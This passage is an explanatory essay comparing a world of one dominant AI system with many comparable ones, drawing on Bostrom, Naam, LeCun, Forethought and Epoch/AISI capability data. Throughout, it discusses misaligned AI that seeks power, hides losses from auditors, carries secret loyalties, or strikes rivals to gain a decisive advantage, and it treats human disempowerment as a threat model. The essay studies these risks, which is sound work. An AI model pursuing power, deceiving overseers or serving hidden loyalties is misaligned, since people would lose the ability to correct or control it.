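# Would a world of many AI systems be safer than one dominant system?

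## What it means to say that many AI systems are safer than one

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end up concentrated, with one system or owner far ahead of the rest, or spread among many systems of similar strength. People who study AI disagree about which outcome would be less dangerous for humanity. The technology writer Ramez Naam calls the two futures "Singleton" and "Plural". In Singleton, trustworthy people build one extremely powerful AI before anyone else does, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. In Plural, almost everyone has access to powerful AI models, and safety comes from the checks that the many users and models place on one another. Naam prefers Plural. He expects accidents and malicious use in it, but he blames some of the worst catastrophes of the last century on too much power in too few hands, and he puts the burden of proof on those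 who think AI is an exception. One commenter on his essay objected by asking readers to imagine a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the single-power outcome its usual name, a "singleton", in *What is a Singleton?*. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a much wider audience. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose founders preferred that powerful AI be in many hands rather than one.

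### The terms

A dominant system, or singleton, is a single AI system, or an authority relying on AI, that no rival or coalition can effectively oppose. For example, a government would qualify if its AI could find and disable every hostile army and computer network on Earth. A company with 90% of the chatbot market would not qualify as long as courts, governments and competitors could still stop it. Bostrom's definition requires that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine would each meet that test.

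AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* uses a narrower definition, in which the dominant power is always an AI that holds decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans. The difference matters because two people can both argue against "one system" while one fears a machine that nobody controls and the other fears a company or a state whose machines obey it perfectly. In a March 2024 interview, published in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the concentration of power through companies' proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else.

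A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book, is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. A laboratory would have one if its AI could shut down every rival laboratory's computers within a week and hold off any government that objected. Koichi Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition, which requires the holder to have an effective countermeasure against every possible move by its opponents. By that standard, an AI that outperforms all its rivals at research but cannot stop a missile aimed at its data centre does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

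A multipolar world is one in which several AI systems, or groups of them, hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. For example, five countries might have AI of roughly equal strength, each able to block the other four. Takahashi distinguishes two ways this could happen. In his multipolar scenario, domination is technically possible, but treaties or rivalry prevent it for now. In his ecosystem scenario, machine intelligence reaches a limit before any system can dominate, leaving a web of interdependent AI agents that people can no more switch off than they can the power grid. Both fit the broad definition, but the second is more stable because it depends on a physical limit rather than on treaties, which governments can break.

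An AI system is aligned when its goals fit what the people it affects would accept, and misaligned when they do not. A trading program that hides losses from auditors, because its training rewarded reported profit, is misaligned. So is a program that faithfully helps a thief. The thief has no complaint, but his victims do. (Many researchers use the word more narrowly, for a system that does what its developer or user intends, and by their usage the thief's program would pass.)

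Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) focuses on misalignment in which problems with a system's objectives lead it to gain and keep power in ways that nobody intended. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, he notes, but unlike a capable AI system seeking power, it does not actively resist the people cleaning it up. Because Carlsmith counts the power-seeking of all misaligned systems together, his argument does not depend on a single AI taking over. A world with many AI systems could still reach the outcome he worries about, the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.

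An open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model behaves. With a closed model, customers send their questions to the company's computers and never receive the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. That delay is the lag, the time a following system needs to reach the leader's current level.

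Being able to alter a model helps both researchers and criminals. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says open-weight models speed up safety research, including his own group's, and distribute power to some extent. He also says that anyone who has the weights can remove some of the model's safety training by training it a little more.

The offense-defense balance compares the cost of doing harm with the cost of preventing or repairing it. Junk e-mail costs almost nothing to send, but filters are cheap too, and most people cope. If one person could make a deadly virus for the price of a car, and governments needed years and billions of dollars to protect their populations against it, offense would have a large advantage. The balance can differ between fields, so we can learn little about deadly viruses from evidence about junk e-mail.

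### Copies, models and owners

People who say "many AI systems" may mean many copies of one model, many different models, or many owners. These often come apart.

A trained model is a file that a company can run on a thousand servers at once, with each copy serving a different customer. Ordinary chatbots serve millions of people this way. All the copies have the same parameters, so they tend to respond to the same input in the same way and share the same flaws. If the model mistakes a certain kind of forged instruction for a genuine one, having a second copy check the first will not help much, because the same forgery will probably fool both.

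Shared goals raise the same difficulty. If training has given a model a goal its makers did not intend, every copy has that goal. The copies would then have little reason to oppose one another, and they could work towards the same end without first making a deal. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers such a case. He writes that if all sufficiently advanced individuals came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and the individuals together would form an "agency" in his broad sense, and hence a singleton. He adds that a singleton can contain an enormous variety of independent agents. So the number of agents does not settle whether there is one power or many, and a thousand copies of one model may count as one system.

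Copies of an AI system may also not count as one system, because they can differ in their instructions, tools, memories and any further training their owners have given them. A copy that negotiates for a buyer and a copy that negotiates for a seller are on opposite sides during the deal. Safety depends on whether they would stay on opposite sides if both could gain at the expense of the people they work for.

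Different models are trained separately, usually by separate developers, as with OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. They offer more protection against a shared flaw than copies of one model do, but how much more depends on how different they are. Developers who train on much the same text with much the same methods may produce models that make many of the same mistakes.

Having many owners means that many people or institutions decide what the systems do. If a hundred governments each downloaded the same open-weight model, there would be a hundred owners but only one model. This would protect them against a tyrant, but not against a flaw in the model they share. If a single company ran twenty quite different models, its board could switch off or redirect them all in an afternoon. The variety would protect against a flaw in any one model, but not against a tyrant who controlled the company.

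The different meanings of "many AI systems" are easy to confuse, as LeCun's own forecast shows. He wants a wide diversity of AI assistants for the same reason that a democracy needs a diverse press. Yet Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) reports that at a conference in July 2025 he also expected the market to settle on a handful of foundation models (the large general models on which other products build), with one or two open ones dominant, much as Linux is among operating systems. If he gets the diversity he wants and his forecast is right, the world would have many owners and many customised assistants, with most of the assistants built on one or two underlying models. That would address his worry about a few companies controlling what everyone reads, but it would do less for someone who worries about a flaw in an underlying model.

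### Three arguments for many

The best-known argument is that good AI systems will stop bad ones, which LeCun compares to the work of police. He told Fridman that many groups will build AI and that some will succeed in making it controllable and safe. If another group's system goes rogue, people can send the safe ones against it, "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". For example, a hostile government's AI that tried to persuade voters with propaganda would have to get past each voter's own assistant, which would be at least as smart and would discard the message like junk mail. LeCun expects gradual progress and quick imitation, so he expects that bad people will not have better technology than good people. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a half-joking version from the same year, in which LeCun suggested building a specialised AI to destroy the malevolent one.

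A separate argument is that open-weight models make protection more widely available. LeCun is a prominent advocate of this argument too, and the analogy is to open-source software, whose code anyone may read and improve. At the 2025 conference the moderator, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, asked him for empirical evidence that openness makes AI safer. LeCun pointed to the software that runs the internet and mobile networks, which he said is open because open platforms are safer. More people look at them, he said, and bugs get fixed faster. He added that academics can study a model's safety much more easily when they can run it on their own machines and modify it. Naam emphasizes access more than inspection. He thinks a world in which almost everyone has powerful AI is harder to attack or subjugate. The police argument could work with closed models alone if several companies had them,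 whereas the open-weight argument is about giving everyone else the means of defense.

Hanson has long argued that law and property rights can bind a society of AI systems. He thinks people should care more about whether future machines respect the law than about whether they share human values. The analogy is with market societies, where strangers who want different things trade peacefully because each gains from secure contracts and ownership. A retired woman can live on shares in firms run by younger and cleverer people, and those people do not normally take the shares from her. If AI systems traded with one another on a large scale, the argument goes, they too would need contracts and ownership, and a system that robbed humans would weaken rules it relied on itself. This requires less of AI developers than the police argument does, because the machines need not be benevolent. But it does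 require many of them, because under a dominant system people would keep their property only as long as that system allowed it.

### What to check, and in what order

A fair comparison between many AI systems and one dominant system changes only how power is divided and holds other conditions equal, above all how likely any given system is to be misaligned. Otherwise, either arrangement can be made to look safer by comparing its best case with the other's worst, such as a well-behaved crowd of AI systems with a single tyrant, or a benevolent world government with a crowd of criminals who have superhuman tools.

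Each of the three arguments assumes that the systems stay roughly comparable in power. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on this question, describes the natural first thought that one system will dominate if it gains power quickly compared with the time it takes for a second such system to appear.

A world with one AI system a year ahead of fifty others may look multipolar even if the fifty cannot stop the leader. If the systems will not stay comparable in capability, the police cannot enforce the law against the leader and others keep their property only as long as the leader allows it, so there is little point in taking the argument for many systems further.

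If many systems have similar power, safety also depends on how many of them are aligned and whether the misaligned ones would go wrong separately or together. If ten equally powerful systems share the same hidden flaw, none of them would police the others. The distinction between many copies of one model, many different models, and many owners matters most here.

The balance between offense and defense comes last because its effect depends on how many attackers there are and how strong they are. Suppose a hundred systems have equal power and ninety-nine are aligned. If defense takes few resources, the ninety-nine can contain the misaligned one and repair whatever it breaks. If a single release of an engineered virus can kill millions before anyone responds, the ninety-nine may only be able to limit the damage.

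## State the comparison between one dominant system and many

In a 2026 talk in London, the science writer Matt Ridley told his audience to call AI "them" instead of "it". According to *Ridley*, the Rational Optimist Society's report of the talk, he said that viruses and great white sharks try to kill us but never win, because their competitors hold them back. He expects an ecosystem of AI species that keep one another in check in the same way.

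Whether he is right depends on how many of the species would be hostile to people, and on whether one of them might outclass the rest. There are examples in nature that support him and examples that don't. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that *Homo sapiens*' superior technology probably helped drive the Neanderthals and Denisovans to extinction. The claim that many AI systems are safer than one can't be judged true or false until someone specifies which systems are being compared.

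### What could stand on each side

An aligned dominant system might stop wars and intercept engineered viruses while leaving people free to run their own affairs, and no criminal or general could overrule it. This is roughly Naam's Singleton. But it is hard to get such a system and to know that it is aligned.

A misaligned dominant system is the opposite extreme. For example, a system whose training rewarded industrial output might take over farmland and power plants to produce more, and nobody could correct the mistake.

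A dominant system may also obey a few people, such as a general, a party leadership or a company's board. Such a system counts as misaligned, but better engineering would not help, because it already does exactly what its owners want. The owners are human and need food and air, so they might leave most people alive. They also quarrel and grow old, so their rule might one day end. If the system kept enforcing their orders after they died, that hope would be lost.

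A population of many systems can vary just as much. If ninety-five out of a hundred equally strong systems are aligned, the danger comes from what the other five can do before anyone stops them. If half are aligned, it matters whether that half cooperates and whether attacking takes fewer resources than defending. If ninety-five are misaligned, they may well keep one another in check, but their competition would do little to protect people.

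Some comparisons are easy. A mostly aligned population is better than a misaligned dominant system, and an aligned dominant system is better than a mixed population. The comparison is harder when a few people control the dominant system. That is frightening, but a mostly misaligned population may be worse, because a dictator wants people to rule, while misaligned systems may have no use for people. A mostly aligned population looks much better than the dictatorship, unless a single misaligned system can kill everyone.

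A government can influence how many AI projects there are, but it will find out only later what kind of system they produced. So anyone choosing between one dominant system and many has to do so without knowing how either would turn out.

### The case for many

Naam (2026), in *Plural AI*, an interview with the publication Superalignment, objects to a dominant system mostly because of the people who would control it. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States at three. His father learned how much the Egyptian government had lied only when he could read uncensored books in America. Naam calls the concentration of power the greatest risk, and says the remedies people propose against the misuse of AI are themselves a risk factor for totalitarianism.

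Naam puts AI in the same category as the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone, not nuclear weapons. During the interview he read out a papal bull of 1501, in which Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and concluded that full control over the presses was necessary. Naam thinks the pope was right to fear for his institution but not for the world, since Martin Luther soon used the presses to break the Church's monopoly. The story is a good reason to distrust rulers who call a technology too dangerous for ordinary people, but a weaker reason to think the technology is safe. Nobody could have used a printing press to kill a million people in a week, and a ruler with selfish motives can still be right that something is dangerous.

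A dominant system also removes outside correction. Naam would like the whole AI community to use its systems to check one another. If one company's model hides its own mistakes, a rival's model may detect them, and the rival company has a commercial reason to publish what it finds. Under a dominant system, the only remaining checks are the system itself and whatever its owners allow. Naam thinks several competing companies with closed models could also provide this benefit and would be much less risky than a single laboratory, and that open-weight models add further protection against monopoly.

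*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralized AI, gives a longer list of dangers. If one organization held all the capability, an accident there could affect everyone, and it would be the obvious target for thieves and extortionists. It would put less effort into attacking its own models to find flaws than a whole industry does, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to fool it. Ruthless people would compete to run it. It might slowly lose sight of its purpose, as many large institutions do; the post's example is the boards that approve research on human subjects. It could also permanently lock in its values against the wishes of much of humanity.

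Trying to build a dominant system could provoke an attack, even if the system would have turned out aligned. Several rival powers hold weapons that could destroy civilization. If one of them seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, the others might attack while they still could.

Most of the other dangers depend on the kind of dominant system. Corruption needs human managers, and an aligned system would not impose values that people reject. The listed dangers count most heavily against a system that obeys a few people, which is also the kind that Naam's historical evidence concerns. The dictatorships of the last century are good evidence of what people do with unchecked power, but much weaker evidence of what an AI system that nobody controls would do.

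Asked what evidence would change his preference, Naam said he would have to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". He seems to doubt that one bad system could do irreparable damage while so many others are around. That is a claim about the offense-defense balance, not about freedom or dictatorship, so evidence could in principle settle it. But Naam demands extremely strong evidence, not just hypotheticals, and the strongest evidence that one system can kill everyone may not exist until a system has done so.

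### The case for one, or for few

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, not care, and he points out that we cannot uninvent a technology.

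Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In his example, anybody could make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the secret for long, because physicists elsewhere would rediscover it, and they could not confiscate all the world's glass and metal. Among the millions of people able to build a bomb, a few would want to use one, out of hatred, for extortion, because of mental illness or just to see what would happen. He calls the people who would do this even if it badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual".

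Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes the example. It is the claim that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when the stakes are highest, and the motives of people and governments vary widely. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

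The more destructive a technology is, the less it matters how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend that year making a disease that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction would not help much either. Bostrom considers a new technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, and treats one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive as roughly equally likely values for the true figure. Over so wide a range, halving the number of would-be destroyers would rarely prevent devastation, and he suggests that it might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%.

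Bostrom thinks general protection would come from policing good enough to intercept anyone preparing mass destruction, together with global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, while AI analyzes the recordings in real time. If this cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. He argues against waiting for strong evidence before starting, because building such a system would take many years, while a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction within days of the discovery behind it.

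Bostrom thus gives a reason for strong central authority where defense is otherwise hopeless, but he also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a sufficiently bad ideology captured it, he writes, political progress could end for good. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall. His argument also supports something narrower than dominance in every field. An authority would need to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and prevent conflicts that would devastate civilization, but it could leave states to disagree about most other things. He acknowledges that a superpower able to impose order in an emergency would also meet the requirement.

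People who favor a single AI project apply the urn to AI itself. They treat each attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, as a draw that may produce an aligned or a misaligned system. More projects mean more draws, and so a greater chance that at least one is bad, even if competition doesn't lead any project to cut corners. The argument also assumes that a bad draw does more harm than a good draw can prevent. Its defenders point out that people die easily and do not come back, and that a hostile system might gain control by threatening a small number of people, without having to kill everyone. They doubt that a three-month head start for an aligned system would help much. They would prefer one closely supervised project that uses any aligned system it produces for alignment research before it draws again.

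Their opponents think that one successful project can make later ones safer. A responsible laboratory might find a method that reliably produces aligned systems and share it, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces systems that seek power. Either result could change how every other project works, and five projects are more likely than one to produce such a result. The argument is weakest where it relies on sharing, because a company would be giving valuable secrets to its competitors.

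The argument for one project is also incomplete, because a single project can draw many times. A laboratory that trains a new model every six months makes ten draws in five years. Merging the projects reduces the number of draws only if the merged project is slower or more careful than the separate ones would have been.

### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, weighs these considerations in more detail, though Forethought describes it as a rough research note. Its question is narrower than the choice between one dominant system and many, since China would still have its own AI, but the considerations are much the same.

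Fewer competitors should mean less pressure to neglect safety. Forethought expects this effect but thinks it may be modest, because regulation could also restrain several companies, and competition gives companies reasons to scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety work. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power might give the United States a bigger lead, and so more time to pause at the dangerous moment. But China might respond by pooling its own, or try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If Washington had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, pausing could be politically harder even with a longer lead.

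Security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with. It would also attract more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it could have more buildings and employees to guard than the separate projects combined.

Forethought is less ambivalent about the risk of concentrated power. With one project, no Western rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the rest of the world, so other people would be weaker relative to it. It would work more closely with the US government. Someone could also more easily give the AI a secret loyalty, training it to serve a particular person while it appears to serve everyone. The designers could add checks and balances, but Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it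 had huge power. Competing companies, by contrast, need to keep selling good products to survive.

Forethought finds it "very unclear" whether merging AI projects into one would be good or bad, but its best guess is that merging would be net bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought says this guess could be wrong if, for example, only a single project could protect its models from theft, regulation failed to restrain the companies, or the risk from misaligned AI outweighed the risk of dictatorship. Its researchers put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and they had not modeled the trade-off between these two risks. A reader who thinks misalignment is much more likely could accept nearly all of the analysis and still prefer one project.

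Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the choice between them. For example, it suggests that a central project could do only the basic training and safety testing, and then have to share models close to the best available with private companies that adapt and sell them. This would limit the number of draws without giving one organization control over how everybody uses the results. If there were several projects, a central body could decide who may train a much more capable system. Forethought's later note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes the most desirable form of a project in which a group of countries would develop AGI together.

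### How many bad systems does it take?

Much of the disagreement comes down to how many dangerous systems it takes to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each AI system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it would cause a catastrophe if it could. One dominant system then gives a 20% risk. With five equally strong systems, the risk is about 67% if one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but about 0.03% if all five must be dangerous. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real probabilities. They also assume that the systems go wrong independently, which may not be true of systems with similar training.

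If one dangerous system is enough for a catastrophe, people are safe only when all five systems are safe. The chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the risk is 67%. If it takes three dangerous systems, the risk is the sum of the chances of exactly three (5.12%), exactly four (0.64%) and all five (0.03%), which is 5.8%. If it takes all five, the risk is 0.03%.

| What it takes to cause a catastrophe | Risk if each system is dangerous with probability 0.2 | Risk if each is dangerous with probability 0.6 |
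|---|---|---|
| One dominant system is dangerous | 20% | 60% |
| At least one of five | 67% | 99% |
| At least two of five | 26% | 91% |
| At least three of five | 5.8% | 68% |
| All five | 0.03% | 7.8% |

The offense-defense balance determines which row applies. An engineered virus that spreads before anyone can respond and Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb both belong in the row where one dangerous system is enough. If dangerous systems have to overpower the safe ones to do serious harm, and neither side has an advantage, the dangerous systems need a majority. If defense is so easy that a single safe system can protect everybody, a catastrophe requires all five to be dangerous. If each system has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, five systems are more than three times as risky as one when one dangerous system is enough, and less than a third as risky when a majority is needed.

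Adding systems can also increase the risk under the majority rule. If each system has a 0.6 probability of being dangerous, three or more of the five are dangerous 68% of the time, compared with a 60% risk from one dominant system. More systems reduce the risk only when that probability is below 0.5. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in juries in 1785: adding jurors makes a majority verdict more reliable if each juror is usually right and less reliable if each is usually wrong. So the argument that good systems will outvote bad ones depends on most systems being good.

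Competition could cancel the benefit of having several systems if racing made each one more likely to be dangerous. If a single unhurried project has a 0.2 probability of producing a dangerous system, then under the majority rule five systems are safer as long as the probability for each stays below about 0.33. If one dangerous system is enough, the probability for each of the five would have to be about 0.044 to match the single system.

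These figures leave out Naam's main worry, which is that people might abuse a dominant system that works as they intend. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the owners of such a system would use it to rule permanently. The chance of avoiding both disasters is then 0.8 times 0.7, or 56%, so the dominant system's risk rises from 20% to 44%. If rivals would prevent such a takeover, five systems look even better than before under the majority rule. But if one dangerous system is enough to cause disaster, five systems still look worse unless the chance of abuse is above about 59%. This calculation treats permanent dictatorship and human extinction as equally bad, and many people would not.

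Defense can be easier in some technologies than in others, which weakens the case for having many AI systems, because a dangerous system could attack where defenders are weaker. If it can choose between attacking computer networks, where defenders might repair the damage, and releasing a virus that they cannot stop in time, a majority of good systems protects people only if it can defend against both.

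## Check whether the systems would stay comparable in power

The calculation with five systems treated them as equally strong, so it holds only if none pulls far ahead. That depends on what makes a system powerful and how quickly a lead can grow.

### What power consists of

A system's power depends partly on its capability, meaning the difficulty of the problems it can solve. It also depends on how many copies can run at once, and therefore on how much computing power its owner has. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats AI power as roughly capability multiplied by the number of chips. By that measure, a country with slightly worse models but three times as many chips is ahead.

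Running more copies of an AI system doesn't help with a task that none of the copies can do. For example, a thousand copies of a program that cannot read Russian will not translate a Russian letter. Extra copies help most when the work divides into pieces, such as searching millions of lines of code for security holes.

Power also depends on access to the physical world, since a system that designs a weapon still needs a factory to make it. Human backing may matter more than anything else for now, because a government can cut off a company's electricity or seize its chips, however good the company's model is. Most published measurements cover only capability, so similar scores do not prove that the systems' owners are equally powerful.

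### How a lead could grow

A small lead could turn into a large one if AI speeds up AI research. A laboratory with a slightly better system can use it to design the next one sooner than its rivals and start the following round further ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine ten thousand copies of an AI doing AI research. If the copies made research ten times faster, their owner would do a decade of work in a year.

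Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI systems would stay comparable in power in their 2008 debate. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design could advance so quickly that the project behind it would overtake the rest of the world. He noted that human brains have much the same design as chimpanzee brains and are only a few times larger, yet humans are enormously more powerful. He argued that an AI, unlike a person, could rewrite the program that does its thinking, and the improved program could then rewrite itself again.

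Hanson thought growth would be spread more widely. He argued that economies have always used tools to make better tools, and that most progress comes from many small innovations that no single group produces or keeps to itself. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools for thinking and used them to improve those same tools. The team did brilliant work but did not leave everyone else behind, because it still depended on thousands of things other people made.

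The AI industry has so far looked more like Hanson's picture. Leading models come from large companies that spend enormous sums on chips and data, and competitors soon match those models. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once AI does most of the research. Both men could have expected a close race until then, so the race so far is only weak evidence against him.

The main disagreement is over how much each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, one four months behind the other.

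- If the speed of progress rises in proportion to capability, both grow exponentially. The leader stays ahead by the same ratio forever.
- If the speed rises only with the square root of capability, then capability grows with the square of time. Eight months after the leader starts, it is four times as capable as the follower. After forty months it is only about 1.2 times as capable, although it is still four months ahead.
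- If the speed rises with the square of capability, growth explodes towards a fixed date. One month before that date the leader is five times as capable as the follower, and three days before it, about forty times.

No real process reaches infinity, so the last case could hold only for a while. The leader could still become dominant if it gained a decisive strategic advantage in that time.

There are reasons to expect diminishing returns when an AI improves itself. Developers have to multiply the computing power they use in training to get steady improvements, and their budgets and staff have also grown rapidly, so steady progress is not evidence that AI could sustain the same pace with fixed resources. Training a large model takes months, which allows few rounds of improvement before a close rival catches up, and power stations and chip factories take years to build. However, an AI might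 improve much faster without training a successor from scratch, for example by learning new skills as it works or rewriting the software around the model.

Size may also limit AI systems less than it limits companies and empires. A large company loses much of the advantage of its size to office politics, slow communication and employees who pursue their own interests. Copies of one model might share goals and exchange information far faster than people can talk. If so, a leading system could keep growing past the size at which a human organization becomes unwieldy.

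### What a lag is worth

If capability doubles every D months and a rival is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable. With a four-month lag, the leader is twice as capable if doubling takes four months and 16 times as capable if it takes one month.

| Rival's lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 3 times |
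| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times | 128 times |

Reports that "the gap is only a few months" can be misleading, because the difference in ability can grow even if the number of months stays the same or shrinks. If a four-month lag gives the leader a twofold advantage and progress then speeds up fourfold, the lag would have to fall to one month to keep the advantage at twofold.

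The formula needs a measure of capability that doubles, and the usual one is task length. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length has doubled roughly every four to seven months, depending on the period. But a system that can do sixteen-hour tasks is not necessarily sixteen times as powerful as one limited to one-hour tasks. The tests are largely software work and do not measure how many copies, factories or allies a system has. A model that succeeds half the time may also be useless for an attack that has to work the first time. Power can also increase in jumps, since two systems with quite different task lengths may both fail to break into a well-defended network until one improves enough to succeed.

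### How far apart the systems are now

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the highest score for about twelve months. OpenAI's o1 has had the longest lead since then, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

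These figures are good evidence against a runaway leader so far, but they probably make the race between companies look closer than it is. They count models, so the top model can change while the same company stays ahead. Small differences in score may also mean nothing. In mid-2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 161.0, each with an error range of about 158 to 170. The index also doesn't cover unreleased models, so if a laboratory kept its best system for its own research, its real lead could grow while the published scores stayed close.

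Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Comparisons that use private questions, which developers cannot have trained on, have found a gap almost twice as large as public tests suggest.

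The gap between countries is even larger. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. Even if several American companies had comparably strong systems, one government could still have a lead over all the others.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well models can attack computer systems. In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on these as closed models released four months earlier. The other was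 a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and none of its simulated networks had people defending them.

A cheaper model can partly make up for a lag, because the same money pays for more copies. A run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one Claude run would buy about 70 DeepSeek runs. But the DeepSeek model stopped earlier in the attack, and extra runs don't help if they all get stuck at the same step.

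AISI warned that its estimate might not hold for the latest closed models. Two of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart supports the warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed 17 of the 32 steps on average. It was the strongest open-weight model on these tests at the time. GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps and the leading American models 28.5. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, the American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what the models' owners can do with them rather than what the public can.

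The same article suggests why Kimi K3 looked closer on general tests. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot AI of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would learn little about them. Nobody has proved the accusation, but if followers stay close by copying the leader's answers, the leader could widen the gap by no longer selling access to its best model.

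Overall progress has also sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before, and that growth in METR's task lengths sped up by 40% in late 2024. A four-month lag therefore means a bigger gap in ability than it did in 2023.

The figures on computing power are less reassuring than those on capability. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 machines, only a fraction of the world's total, and finds that the United States hosted about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. Companies' share of that performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A country with five times as many chips could run about five times as many copies of equally good models.

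Followers need much less computing power to match an old model than the leader needed to build it. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations and that training DeepSeek V4-Pro, which scored about the same eight months later, took about a seventh as many. So the spread of ideas keeps capabilities close, but it doesn't give followers the chips to run as many copies of their models as the leader can. If AI did the research, followers would therefore have fewer researchers.

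### Whether a leader could strike in time

Staying close helps rivals only if they can protect themselves before the leader acts. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in *The polarity problem*. In their simplest model, the first AI to become capable enough attacks all potential rivals, and a successful attack permanently disables any rival that has not finished its defense. The leader wins if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to defend itself.

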